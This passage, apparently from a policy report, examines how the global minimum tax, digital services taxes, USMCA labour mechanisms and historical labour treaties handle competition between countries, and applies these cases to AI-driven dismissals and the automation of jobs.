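Bruegel argues that the change could revive some of the competition that the minimum tax was meant to contain, and regrets that no one comprehensively assessed its effects. Many developing countries cannot afford to pay cash refunds, so companies may press them to offer non-refundable incentives instead. If that happens, governments will still compete for investment, but those with larger budgets will have an advantage.

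### How the United States obtained its exemption

The United States has had its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits since 2017. But Republican politicians objected to the global version, especially the third step, which let other countries tax an American group for low-taxed profits it had made elsewhere. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order declaring that the global deal had no force or effect in the United States.

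An order could not stop other governments from taxing the local subsidiaries of American companies, so members of Congress added a retaliatory tax, section 899, to a draft budget bill. It would have raised taxes on the US income of investors and companies from the countries imposing such taxes. In June 2025 the G7, a group of large wealthy economies, accepted that American groups should be exempt from the second and third steps, and Congress dropped section 899.

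On 5 January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories approved the arrangement, called the side-by-side system. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) calls it a landmark decision. Groups with an American parent company are exempt from the second and third steps for financial years beginning in 2026 or later, but the full rules still apply to them for 2024 and 2025, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). They still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that have adopted them.

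The exemption is formally open to any country whose tax system meets conditions including a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax on foreign profits. For now, only the United States qualifies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028, but under the OECD package the common rules are meant to remain the main system.

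Bruegel thinks EU countries had enough market power to apply the third step to American companies. They could also have pointed out that changing the EU's minimum tax directive requires unanimity. But they gave in because they feared retaliation, and negotiators avoided a vote by presenting the exemption as a simplification the directive already allowed.

### Survival or hollowing out

The American minimum tax is weaker than the global one, mainly because it combines a company's profits from all foreign countries. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) gives the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules, it owes another $15 in the second country. Under a 15% tax on the combined $200, it owes only $10, because the $5 it paid above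 15% in the first country counts towards the second. The actual American rate is also slightly lower, between 12.6% and 14%.

This gives American groups a reason to keep using countries without a domestic top-up tax. It also gives other groups a reason to move their parent company to the United States, although they would then face the American tax system in full. If many moved, the second and third steps would apply to less profit.

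The exemption also weakens the pressure on low-tax countries, which adopted domestic top-up taxes partly because other countries would otherwise collect the money. If a low-tax country now abolishes its top-up tax, no other member can collect the missing tax from American groups under the global rules, and only the US government can collect it, under its weaker system.

But abolishing the top-up tax would be expensive. If the €100 million in the first example belongs to an American group, the low-tax country collects €14.75 million with the top-up tax and would collect €5 million without it. It would have to attract almost three times as much American profit to make up the difference. It would also hand the top-up on German or Japanese groups to other governments. It could not abolish the tax for American groups alone, because it would lose recognition for the whole tax.

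American companies would gain less from such a change than the 15% rate would imply, because they can deduct most of the foreign top-up taxes they pay from what they owe under the American minimum tax. Bruegel expects these deductions to displease Congress, whose revenue estimates did not allow for so many countries collecting top-up taxes first.

The evidence since January 2026 suggests that the global minimum tax will survive. Ireland has collected its first large receipts, and Saudi Arabia announced its tax after American groups had won their exemption. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, published in September 2026, finds that the system has not collapsed, as some had feared it would. But the exemption is less than a year old, and companies may not have had time to reorganise. Milin and Georges call the exemption deal a "regrettable and unnecessary setback" but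 prefer it to either the retaliation that Congress had threatened or the end of the minimum tax.

These events suggest that the tax works well against small countries that compete for profits but badly against a large one that can retaliate. The low-tax countries could not punish the coalition for taxing profits on their territory. The United States could, and it obtained an exemption even though the EU, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had already passed the tax into law.

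### Digital services taxes and tariff threats

Digital services taxes met the same resistance. They apply to revenue that large technology companies earn from users in a country, mostly from advertising, online marketplaces and social media. This makes them similar to the sales-based levy on AI described earlier.

France introduced a 3% digital services tax in 2019, and the United Kingdom followed with a 2% tax in 2020. Companies kept selling in both countries but passed some of the cost on. Google added a fee to advertisers' bills, and Amazon raised the fees it charged British sellers. A levy on AI revenue could likewise fall partly on local businesses that use AI.

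The United States considers these taxes discriminatory because most of the companies that pay them are American. During Trump's first term, it announced 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended them before they took effect. In 2021 several European countries agreed to remove their taxes once a new treaty let them tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits based on where the companies' customers were. That treaty never came into force, and Trump's order of January 2025 suspended American participation in the negotiations.

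Canada backed down most visibly. Its first digital services tax payments were due on 30 June 2025, but Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax. The United Kingdom kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May. In August, Trump threatened substantial new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations his administration considered discriminatory.

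These cases show that even when a tax uses a connecting factor that firms can't avoid, a company can ask its home government to fight the tax. They do not show that a tax on digital sales always leads to tariffs, since Canada gave in and the United Kingdom did not have to. Canada was especially vulnerable because it sends most of its exports to the United States. A group of countries might have been in a stronger position, although the coalition behind the minimum tax was much larger and still made concessions.

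Bruegel doubts that the United States will ever accept a treaty that lets other countries tax part of its most successful companies' profits. The countries in the tax negotiations have nevertheless asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

### Why labour rules are harder to enforce this way

The minimum tax starts from the profit figures in the consolidated accounts that large groups already prepare for investors under recognised accounting standards. Tax authorities adjust these figures and need a lot of additional information, but they do not have to discover whether a profit exists. The French authorities, for example, can use the figures to calculate how far a group's tax on its profits in another country falls below the minimum.

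No comparable record exists for AI-driven labour decisions. A group's accounts show its wage costs, but not whether software chose whom to dismiss or whether AI now does the work. Minimum tax returns may include payroll by country, since groups need it to claim the exemption. An authority could use this to find sudden falls in payroll, but it would still have to determine whether the group had automated the work, moved it abroad, given it to a contractor or lost customers. New York's experience with layoff notices suggests that asking employers for the reason is not enough.

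The model rules count independent contractors as employees if they take part in a group's ordinary operations under its direction and control, but exclude the staff of a separate company that supplies a service. This exclusion matters little for the minimum tax because the payroll exemption is small, but a labour rule with the same exclusion would miss much of the work in the earlier cases, such as the moderation that Sama's employees did for Meta.

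Countries could adapt the minimum tax's order of collection to an automation tax if they agreed on how to measure automated tasks. If the lenient country did not charge the tax, the parent company's country could, so the insurer would gain nothing by moving the 1,000 jobs before automating them. The lenient country would then have the same reason to collect the tax itself as the United Arab Emirates has now.

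The method does not work for a rule that requires a human to review dismissals. If a low-tax country does not collect a top-up, another government can collect the same amount, but it cannot review a dismissal in a call centre abroad. It could fine the parent company if it learned that nobody had reviewed the dismissal, but the worker would still be without a job. The lenient country would also gain no revenue by adopting the rule itself, so it would have to want the protection for its own workers or receive something else in return, such as better access to other members' markets.

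## The record of labour clauses in trade agreements

Under labour clauses in trade agreements, a country with lax labour rules may accept stricter ones in return for better access to another country's market. Governments have used these clauses for more than thirty years. Negotiators wrote them for factories, not AI, but in several cases the employer could move the work abroad.

### From the NAFTA side agreement to the USMCA

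The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, with a separate agreement on labour. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the side agreement had 11 guiding principles, but full dispute settlement applied only to a government's persistent failure to enforce its laws on workplace safety, child labour or minimum wages. A complaint about union rights could lead only to talks between ministers.

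An early complaint concerned the American company Sprint, which closed a Spanish-language telemarketing office in San Francisco in July 1994, days before its staff were due to vote on joining a union. The Mexican telephone workers' union complained to its own government under NAFTA's labour side agreement. Ministers held talks, which led to a public forum and a study of how plant closures affect organising, but the process did not get any of the workers their jobs back.

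Later American agreements moved labour rights into the main text. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, also added a rapid response mechanism for individual workplaces. The table compares these tools with those in CAFTA-DR, the Central American agreement.

| Agreement | What the complaining government has to show | What it can do if it wins |
|---|---|---|
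| NAFTA side agreement (1994) | A persistent failure to enforce certain labour laws, in a matter related to trade | Seek a capped fine |
| CAFTA-DR (2006) | A repeated failure to enforce labour law that affects trade | Seek a capped fine |
| USMCA labour chapter (2020) | A repeated failure to enforce labour law; the panel presumes an effect on trade | Withdraw trade benefits |
| USMCA rapid response mechanism (2020) | A denial of union rights at one workplace | Penalise that workplace's goods or services |

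The USMCA also committed Mexico to secret ballots on unions and contracts and to independent labour courts. For decades, many Mexican unions had signed contracts that suited employers and kept pay low. In *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, Bown and Claussen (2024) call the mechanism a new institution for making countries comply with labour rights. It is new mainly because a government can act against a single factory without proving that the other government has failed across the whole country.

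### Why the United States lost its case against Guatemala

In April 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour law. The US government took up the case under the CAFTA-DR trade agreement, and an arbitration panel ruled against the United States in June 2017, more than nine years after the complaint, as Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) recounts.

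The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to make eight employers obey court orders protecting 74 dismissed workers. But the treaty also required the failure to be "sustained or recurring" and to affect trade. The panel decided that a failure affected trade if it gave a competitive advantage to an employer that exported to other members or competed with their products. The United States had to provide evidence of that advantage, but didn't have to prove that prices or exports had changed. The panel found enough evidence for only one employer, a clothing manufacturer, which did not amount to a recurring failure.

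An AI-driven labour decision would be harder to fit into this test. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has moved its 1,000 claims handlers to the neighbouring country, where they cost €35,000 each. That country has since passed a law requiring a manager to check every dismissal that software proposes, but it never enforces the law. The insurer's home government would have to show that:

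1. the office serves customers in another member country, or competes with firms from one;
2. software dismissed people without a manager's check, which the government could probably prove only with the insurer's own records;
3. skipping the checks gave the insurer a competitive advantage;
4. the failure to enforce the law was recurring.

If each check costs €200 and the insurer dismisses 100 people a year, it saves €20,000 a year by skipping the checks, or less than 0.1% of its wage bill. A panel could reasonably doubt that this affects competition. If the law also required managers to check every schedule and rating, and this added 5% to labour costs, the insurer would save €1.75 million a year by ignoring the law. That would be a more convincing competitive advantage, although each dismissed worker would be no worse off than in the first case.

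The USMCA removes much of this difficulty. Its panels presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise. However, its labour chapter covers a limited set of rights, including union rights, protection from forced labour and discrimination, and acceptable minimum wages, hours and safety. A law on human review of dismissals would probably fall outside the chapter, unless the software used to dismiss workers discriminated or punished union members. Replacing staff with AI is usually legal, so the other government would have no violation to ignore.

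### A complaint at a car-parts factory

The rapid response mechanism covers only the rights to organise and to bargain collectively. A case at Akwel Juárez México, a car-parts factory in Ciudad Juárez, shows how it works. The steps below come mostly from *United States and Mexico Announce Course of Remediation at Akwel Juárez México* (2026), a statement by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

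1. On 24 October 2024 a Mexican union and ten workers filed a petition with a committee of US officials. They accused Akwel of refusing to bargain, dismissing workers for their union membership and threatening others.
2. The committee had 30 days to examine the evidence and found it credible. On 22 November the United States asked Mexico to review the factory.
3. The United States also suspended the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods. The goods could still enter the country, but importers did not know what they would eventually owe.
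4. On 6 January 2025, after 45 days, Mexico concluded that Akwel had denied workers their rights.
5. The two governments agreed on a remedy. Akwel had to offer nine workers their jobs back with back pay, or severance if they preferred it. It also had to reorganise its personnel department, discipline the staff responsible and set up an anonymous complaints system.
6. On 28 September 2026 the United States declared the case resolved and resumed customs settlement. Three workers had returned and six had taken severance, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker run by an association of trade-compliance professionals.

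If Mexico had found no violation, or the governments had not agreed on a remedy, the United States could have asked a panel of labour experts to decide. If a panel finds a violation, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or impose penalties. After repeated violations by the same owner, it can block the goods.

Suspending customs settlement puts pressure on a company before anyone has ruled on the complaint. Employers object to this, and Wallace, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, points out that governments do not have to tell a company about the allegations first and seldom involve it in planning the remedy. The process was still slow for the dismissed workers. The case lasted 23 months, far less than the Guatemalan one but much longer than the 75 days ICPA gives as typical. A similar case at the car-parts maker Yazaki took almost ten months, according to USTR's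 *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026).

### Results for unions and pay

By ICPA's count, the United States had opened at least 50 cases by 13 October 2026. The Congressional Research Service gave a lower figure of about 40 in August, partly because official lists are incomplete. All the cases concern workplaces in Mexico. The mechanism formally covers American workplaces too, but only if the employer is already under an enforced order of the US labour board.

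Panels have ruled three times. Two rulings found violations, one at a call centre and one at a mine, and in the other the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over a different mine. Governments settle most cases without a panel.

Of the 32 USMCA labour cases concluded by August 2025, 11 gave workers a new union or a new or revised contract, according to Brookings. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* reports that reinstatement was more common, with dismissed workers getting their jobs back in nearly two-thirds of concluded cases. The US government counted nearly 45,000 workers who had benefited by July 2025, while Mexico has more than five million manufacturing workers.

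The effect on wages is less clear. By September 2024, cases in the car industry had led to eight major contracts covering 21,348 workers. These contracts raised pay by an average of 8.5%, while inflation was 5.5%, so real pay rose by about 2.8%. But Mexican pay was rising anyway, and the government was increasing the minimum wage quickly. PUED-UNAM, a development studies programme at Mexico's national university, estimates that real manufacturing wages rose by 38.8% between 2018 and 2025, or about 4.8% a year. These figures cover different periods and workers, so they do not show that the new unions bargained badly, but the 8.5% alone is weak evidence that the mechanism raised wages.

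The mechanism cannot keep an employer in business. In March 2023 the United States and Mexico agreed on a remedy for VU Manufacturas, a car-parts factory in Piedras Negras. The company closed the factory instead of carrying out the remedy, and more than 400 workers lost their jobs, Mexico News Daily reported. Brookings notes that the company had been close to bankruptcy before the complaint, so labour rights may not have been the main cause of the closure. Still, the mechanism's penalties apply to a factory's exports, so they had no effect once the factory stopped exporting.

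The mechanism also can't reverse a relocation. When the United States opened a case against a Yokohama tyre factory in Mexico in September 2026, it mentioned in its announcement that the company had recently closed a plant in Virginia and laid off nearly 600 people. The case can protect union rights at the Mexican factory, but it can't require Yokohama to reopen the Virginia plant.

### The $16 wage rule for cars

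The USMCA also has a rule meant to reduce the advantage of moving work to low-wage plants. To qualify for duty-free trade, a passenger car must get 40% of its value, and a pickup 45%, from plants where production workers earn at least $16 an hour on average. Car makers can meet up to 10 percentage points of this requirement with spending on wages for research and information technology, and another 5 by making engines, transmissions or advanced batteries in a high-wage plant.

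Most Mexican plants paid far less than $16 an hour when the rule took effect. A car maker could raise pay there, buy more from plants in the United States or Canada, or give up duty-free treatment. The normal US tariff on passenger cars was 2.5%, or $750 on a $30,000 car, so a company had no reason to spend more than the tariff on meeting the rule. The tariff on pickups was 25%, or $7,500 at the same price.

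Producers used all three options, but seldom raised Mexican pay to the threshold. Many already bought enough from high-wage plants or could adjust their purchases, and about a dozen got extra time to comply. The US International Trade Commission's 2023 review found modest gains in American parts production, especially engines and transmissions. Importers paid the 2.5% tariff instead on a growing minority of cars from Mexico. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that some Japanese parts makers planned to triple pay in Mexico to avoid moving production to the United States, but such raises did not become common.

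Inflation has weakened the wage rule. The agreement does not adjust the $16 threshold, which would have had to be about $20 by 2025 to keep its original value. But meeting the rule became much more valuable in April 2025, when the United States put a 25% tariff on imported cars and charged those that met the USMCA rules only on their non-US content.

The rule is weak against automation because it measures average pay, not the number of jobs. Suppose a parts factory has 900 assemblers earning $6 an hour and 100 technicians earning $20. Average pay is $7.40. If machines replace 860 of the assemblers, the average rises to $16 and the factory qualifies, even though nobody got a raise. A wage rule can therefore discourage a company from moving work to lower-paid workers but encourage it to replace those workers with machines.

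### The 2026 review of the USMCA

The agreement required its members to decide in July 2026 whether to extend it for another 16 years. Mexico and Canada wanted to, but the United States refused to renew it in its current form. It stays in force until 2036, and the three countries will review it every year unless they agree to extend it.

The labour chapter and the rapid response mechanism have not changed. Labour was on the agenda when American and Mexican negotiators met in July, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects the harder labour questions to need more work in 2027. ICPA found no published proposal from any of the three governments to amend the labour chapter. The public can comment until 12 January 2027, ahead of the next review. Some unions want the mechanism to cover more industries and rights, and to apply equally to American and Canadian workplaces.

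The dispute also affects what members receive for their labour commitments. In July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs of 10% on Canada and Mexico for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, but exempted goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA. A Mexican factory therefore has more to lose if a labour case ends its duty-free treatment. But Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that the United States now charges a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. If a large member raises tariffs on its partners anyway, smaller countries have less reason to accept stricter labour rules in exchange for access to its market.

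### Cambodia's reward for better factories

Cambodia's 1999 clothing agreement with the United States used rewards instead of penalties. At the time, quotas limited how much clothing most developing countries could sell to the United States. If Cambodian factories substantially complied with labour law, Cambodia could receive up to 14% more quota a year, and later up to 18%.

The ILO began inspecting Cambodian factories in 2001 and published its findings by factory name after giving employers time to correct problems. The reward went to the country, so a factory could have tried to benefit from its competitors' good behaviour. The government made this harder by giving export licences only to factories that accepted inspections.

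The quotas ended worldwide on 31 December 2004, and the reward ended with them. Cambodia's clothing exports and employment kept growing until the financial crisis of 2008, although many people had expected buyers to leave for China. Cambodia's reputation for decent conditions may have helped, as did temporary American and European limits on Chinese clothing. Inspections continued with money from donors, the government, employers and clothing brands.

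The programme stopped naming factories in 2006. In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (2012), Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown and colleagues found that compliance then improved more slowly but did not fall back to its original level. Factories that sold to reputation-conscious brands complied better. The programme resumed naming factories in 2014.

Union rights in Cambodia improved less than factory conditions. In January 2014, security forces killed at least four people during garment workers' protests over pay. In 2020, the EU withdrew part of the country's trade preferences because of human rights violations, including restrictions on unions.

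A trade agreement that rewarded decent treatment of data labellers or call-centre staff in a similar way would need something valuable to offer. Access to the American clothing market was valuable because quotas limited it, but American companies can already buy data labelling from almost any country without a quota or tariff. Inspectors can see a blocked fire exit, but to check conditions in these jobs they would also need access to the employer's records and probably to its software.

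### What studies of many agreements find

Individual cases do not show whether labour clauses work in general. Researchers have compared countries with and without them, but governments that accept such clauses may already have been planning to improve their labour laws.

Some of the improvement in labour rights comes before an agreement takes effect. Moonhawk Kim's *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012) found that countries strengthened these rights before signing trade agreements with the United States, apparently to become acceptable partners. Mexico's reforms before the USMCA fit this pattern. Under this pattern, the larger country has most of its influence before signing, when it can still refuse the deal.

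Agreements can also affect enforcement. Sabina Dewan and Lucas Ronconi (2018), in *U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Enforcement of Labor Law in Latin America*, found that countries that signed agreements with the United States employed more labour inspectors and carried out more inspections. This is encouraging because Davies and Vadlamannati found, as described earlier, that governments compete more through weak enforcement than through weak laws. But more inspections may not improve conditions, and Dewan and Ronconi's study does not separate the effect of the labour clause from that of the rest of the agreement.

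*Labor Clauses in Trade Agreements* (2022), by Céline Carrère, Marcelo Olarreaga and Damian Raess, found no general reduction in trade from labour clauses. Exports from low-income countries tended to rise when the clauses included cooperation between governments. This weakens the common objection from developing countries that labour clauses are a disguised way to keep out their goods. However, clauses with few penalties are also less likely to restrict trade.

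Labour clauses can also backfire. *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and colleagues, 2023) found that agreements without a ban on child labour reduced work among teenagers and increased school enrolment, while agreements with a ban had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that a ban in export industries pushes children into worse-paid work elsewhere, so their families need them to work more. If a ban on replacing workers with AI covered only exporters, it could similarly move job losses to firms that sell domestically.

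These studies suggest that labour clauses can improve laws and inspections without reducing trade, especially when a country wants an agreement. They provide much less evidence that the clauses raise pay, and none measures whether firms stop moving jobs.

### From factories to call centres and software

The USMCA call-centre case involves the work closest to what AI is now changing. In November 2023, the Mexican telephone workers' union, which had complained about Sprint almost thirty years earlier, accused Atento of dismissing union organisers at a call centre in Hidalgo. The panel found that Atento had denied workers their rights, and its ruling became public in August 2025. According to USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds Denial of Rights by Atento* (2025), this was the first successful labour case under any trade agreement's dispute system.

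The USMCA panel had to decide whether the mechanism covered the call centre. A workplace qualifies if it supplies something that the two countries trade, or something that competes with the other country's goods or services. Atento's staff in Hidalgo mainly collected debts for a bank's customers in Mexico. The panel ruled that this was not trade with the United States, even if other Atento offices served American customers. But American companies sold call-centre services in Mexico, so Atento competed with them and the mechanism applied.

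The ruling therefore extends the mechanism to service work that never crosses a border, but it leaves the United States without an obvious penalty. The panel observed that the remedies focus on exports. According to *Lessons from the First U.S. Win in a Trade and Labor Dispute* (2025), a legal analysis, it is hard to see how tariffs could help against a call centre. The treaty allows penalties on services, but no earlier case showed how to apply them. Governments can still agree on a remedy. USTR's *United States and Mexico Announce Course of Remediation at Transportista KAMU* (2026) describes one for a trucking company, although its lorries, unlike phone calls, have to stop at the border.

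Suppose the insurer moves its 1,000 claims handlers to Mexico, where they settle claims for American customers. If it uses software to identify and dismiss union organisers, the mechanism applies just as it would if a manager had chosen them. If the software dismisses the slowest handlers, the mechanism does not apply, because speed is not a union right. If the insurer replaces all the handlers with software, it may owe them severance under Mexican law, but a union can use the mechanism only if the insurer did so to avoid bargaining or punish organising.

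Even if a violation were proven, customs officers would have no shipment to hold and no customs entry or tariff benefit to suspend, because a settled claim reaches the United States as data. The American government could instead try, within the limits of trade law, to penalise the insurer's payments to its Mexican office or restrict its right to sell insurance. Either measure would rely on the government's power over the firm's access to customers.

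The existing tools fit better where AI manages people who make physical goods. If a car-parts factory lets software set shifts and dismiss workers, its products still go through customs, and its workers can file a petition if the software punishes union members. To protect them from other automated dismissals, the three governments would have to add human review to the rights in the USMCA. To protect call centre workers and data labellers, they would also have to agree on a penalty that doesn't depend on customs.

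## Labour treaties and directives that tried to stop relocation, 1906 to 2025

Governments signed treaties on labour conditions long before they put labour clauses in trade agreements. Treaties on poisonous matches and on ships' crews affected employers even in countries that had not joined, but a treaty on working hours did not. European rules on mass dismissals have changed the terms of plant closures more often than they have prevented closures.

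### White phosphorus in matches

Nineteenth-century manufacturers used white phosphorus to make matches that lit on any surface. The phosphorus fumes could destroy workers' jawbones, a disease called phossy jaw. By 1898 two French chemists, Henri Sévène and Émile Cahen, had developed a much safer compound that worked about as well. The British company Bryant & May acquired their patent rights in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*.

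A country that banned white phosphorus matches on its own put its exporters at a disadvantage, because foreign rivals could keep selling them. In 1905 delegates at a conference in Berne therefore drafted a ban that would take effect only if Japan and every country represented there joined, which gave each of them a veto. In 1906 Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland dropped the condition and signed. Britain's Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, told Parliament that the government had instructed its delegates not to sign, but he postponed explaining why (Hansard, 1906).

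The convention required members to ban the import and sale of these matches as well as their manufacture. A manufacturer that moved to a non-member could therefore no longer sell them at home. Members' exporters still faced competition from these matches in non-member countries, but each new member closed another market to them.

Britain passed its own ban on white phosphorus matches in 1908 and joined the international convention that December (UK Treaty Series, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention*, 1909). Ten countries had ratified the convention by the First World War. Another 13, including China, India and Japan, followed after the ILO recommended it in 1919, the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported. Countries that joined late had five years before the convention took effect for them, according to the list of parties in the Dutch treaty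 database Verdragenbank (*Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*). This gave their manufacturers time to switch.

The United States never joined. Congress doubted that it had the power to regulate factories within a state, so in 1912 it taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unprofitable, and banned their import and export. In the ten-firm model described earlier, a high automation tax drove firms abroad. The import ban kept American match makers from escaping their tax this way, and they had little reason to try because they could use the safer compound. The Diamond Match Company had given up its American patent on that compound in 1911. Before then, a ban on white phosphorus could have put its competitors out of business.

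It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Several of the first members already had a ban, and France's state match monopoly had already switched to the substitute, so joining required little change from them. Britain's change of mind is better evidence that the treaty mattered, although the substitute was also better established by 1908.

### The eight-hour day

The ILO's first conference, held in Washington in 1919, adopted the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*, which limited industrial workers to eight hours a day and 48 a week and came into force in June 1921. It was much more expensive for employers than the match ban. A factory that cut its working week from 54 hours to 48 without cutting weekly wages paid 12.5% more per hour of labour, though higher productivity could offset the increase.

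Employers could escape the convention's limit on working hours without moving a factory, because orders and new investment could go to countries with longer hours. The convention did not restrict imports from those countries. The ILO's founding rules allowed economic measures against a country that broke a convention, but only if that country had ratified it, so a government could avoid these penalties by not ratifying.

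Many governments waited for their competitors to ratify. By April 1925 seven countries had ratified, but Austria and Italy had done so only on condition that others followed (Hansard, 1925). By November 1930 nine had ratified in full and five, including France, had ratified conditionally (Hansard, 1930).

France's ratification depended on Britain and Germany ratifying too. Neither made a similar promise or ratified, so France's ratification never took effect. A conditional promise can still be a sensible way to cooperate. If each of the three countries had promised to ratify once the other two did, all three promises would have taken effect together.

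Fear of competition does not explain every decision. Belgium depended heavily on exports, but it passed an eight-hour law in 1921 and later ratified the hours convention without conditions. British governments also objected to details, such as overtime limits that conflicted with agreements for railway workers. Harold Butler recalls in *The First International Labour Conference, 1919* that employers' delegates met the day before the conference and then jointly proposed important amendments to the convention.

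Working hours fell in many countries anyway. In 1924 a British minister listed France, Belgium, Japan, Italy and Poland among the countries that limited hours without having ratified the convention (Hansard, 1924). Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were among those that had introduced eight-hour laws or regulations since the war. Unions had grown stronger, and governments feared unrest. But a government could reverse a national law more easily than a treaty commitment. Germany had no treaty obligation to keep the eight-hour day, and in December 1923 it allowed many employers to extend the working day to ten hours.

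Hansard (1938) reports that 18 countries had ratified the convention in full by that year and four had ratified it conditionally. The convention did not fail completely, but it never achieved its purpose of binding the largest industrial competitors to one another.

### AKZO and the rules on mass dismissals

European governments faced the same question when they planned a common market in the 1950s. Hellsten (2005), in *On Social and Economic Factors in the Developing European Labour Law*, describes the 1956 Ohlin report for the ILO, which rejected general harmonisation of labour rules. The report argued that countries with better conditions usually had higher productivity to pay for them, that exchange rates could offset remaining differences, and that strong unions would keep conditions improving.

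France was less confident and obtained the right to protect its industries if the other members' overtime rules had not caught up with its own by the end of 1962. It never used that right. This supports the Ohlin report, although labour was scarce in those years, so employers had to compete for workers.

By the early 1970s governments were more worried about investment moving abroad. Hellsten quotes Michael Shanks, then a senior European Commission official, on why the German chancellor, Willy Brandt, supported common European rules. German employers argued that stronger worker protection at home would make them less competitive. Common rules would weaken that argument and give companies less reason to invest elsewhere.

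The best-known account of how the rules on mass dismissals began concerns AKZO, a Dutch-German chemicals company. According to Hellsten, AKZO dismissed about 5,000 workers in 1973 because of the oil crisis and apparently chose the countries where dismissals were cheapest. The barrister Michael Ford also writes in *Anti-Social Europe* (2015) that the company worked out where redundancies would cost least.

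The oil crisis could not have prompted the proposal for the directive. The directive's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cites an opinion on the proposal published in April 1973, six months before the crisis began. AKZO's cuts could have prompted it, since the company had announced large cuts a year before that opinion. *‘Verzet=Bezet’* (Knotter, 2026), a history of Dutch factory occupations, dates the plan to close AKZO's Enka fibre plant in Breda to April 1972.

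The claim that AKZO compared dismissal costs is plausible but unproven. Hellsten takes it from a labour-law textbook, not from company records. AKZO had another reason to close plants, because European companies could make far more synthetic fibre than they could sell.

The 1975 directive on collective redundancies required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" and to notify the authorities. Dismissals could normally take effect no sooner than 30 days after that notice, and governments could allow the authorities to extend the wait. France wanted the directive to cover the reasons for dismissal, but the final text left these to national law and set no minimum severance pay. The directive needed every government's consent, which probably helps explain why it was so modest.

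If AKZO did choose the cheapest countries, these rules would hardly have changed its choice. For the insurer in the earlier examples, waiting 30 days to replace its 1,000 claims handlers would postpone about €3.3 million of savings, whereas severance pay of €30,000 each would cost €30 million. Hellsten found that Finland and Denmark generally required no severance pay, while payments in Austria, Germany and Spain were among the highest in the EU. A company could still save a lot by dismissing people where the law entitled them to less severance pay.

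The directive did change some national laws. In December 1974 a British minister told Parliament that the directive required nothing beyond the government's own plans, according to Hansard (1974). The European Court of Justice disagreed in *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)* (1994). Britain required employers only to consider a union's views and give reasons for rejecting them, but the court ruled that the directive required employers to seek an agreement.

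A 1992 amendment dealt with decisions made at a head office abroad. A subsidiary that fails to consult its staff can no longer defend itself by saying that its parent company withheld the necessary information. The rule would apply to an insurer whose foreign parent decided to replace its claims handlers with software.

Several countries go further and allow such dismissals only as a last resort. Hellsten suspects that this rule restrains multinationals less than local firms, because a multinational can shift profits between its units to make a plant it wants to close look unprofitable.

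### Hoover's move to Scotland and Renault's closure at Vilvoorde

In January 1993 Hoover announced that it would close its vacuum-cleaner factory in Dijon and concentrate production at Cambuslang, near Glasgow. Newspapers reported that Dijon would lose 600 to 700 jobs and Cambuslang would gain 400. According to The Independent, Hoover's American owner, Maytag, made the decision when the 950 workers at Cambuslang accepted extensive changes to their working conditions.

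De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski, two researchers at a European trade union institute, describe the Cambuslang offer as closer to an order than a proposal. The Herald reported that the Dijon unions had expected their plant to survive with 200 to 300 redundancies at worst. The Scottish unions therefore made concessions before the French workers knew their own plant was in danger.

The French government objected, but the Commission could do very little, as Lambert and Nundy (1993) explained in *Major hails Hoover's move as part of trend*. No European law prevented a company from moving to where labour was cheaper.

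Politicians on both sides treated the case as proof that labour rules determined where companies invested. The Independent's editorial *Cost of the Social Chapter* argued that Hoover would also have considered transport, access to customers and the quality of the workforce. In the same week, Nestlé announced that it would close a factory five miles from Cambuslang, so British labour law did not keep every employer there. In 2003 Hoover announced that it would move most of Cambuslang's production to China, where wages were about a tenth as high, according to Eurofound's *Hoover, Offshoring/Delocalisation in United Kingdom* (2003).

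European works councils bring together employee representatives from a company's plants in different countries. Hellsten traces the idea to the 1970s, and the Commission proposed such councils in 1990. A 1994 directive gave workers the right to one in companies with at least 1,000 employees in the participating countries, including at least 150 in each of two of them. De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski trace the councils' birth to the Hoover case, which came after the idea but may have helped to get the directive passed.

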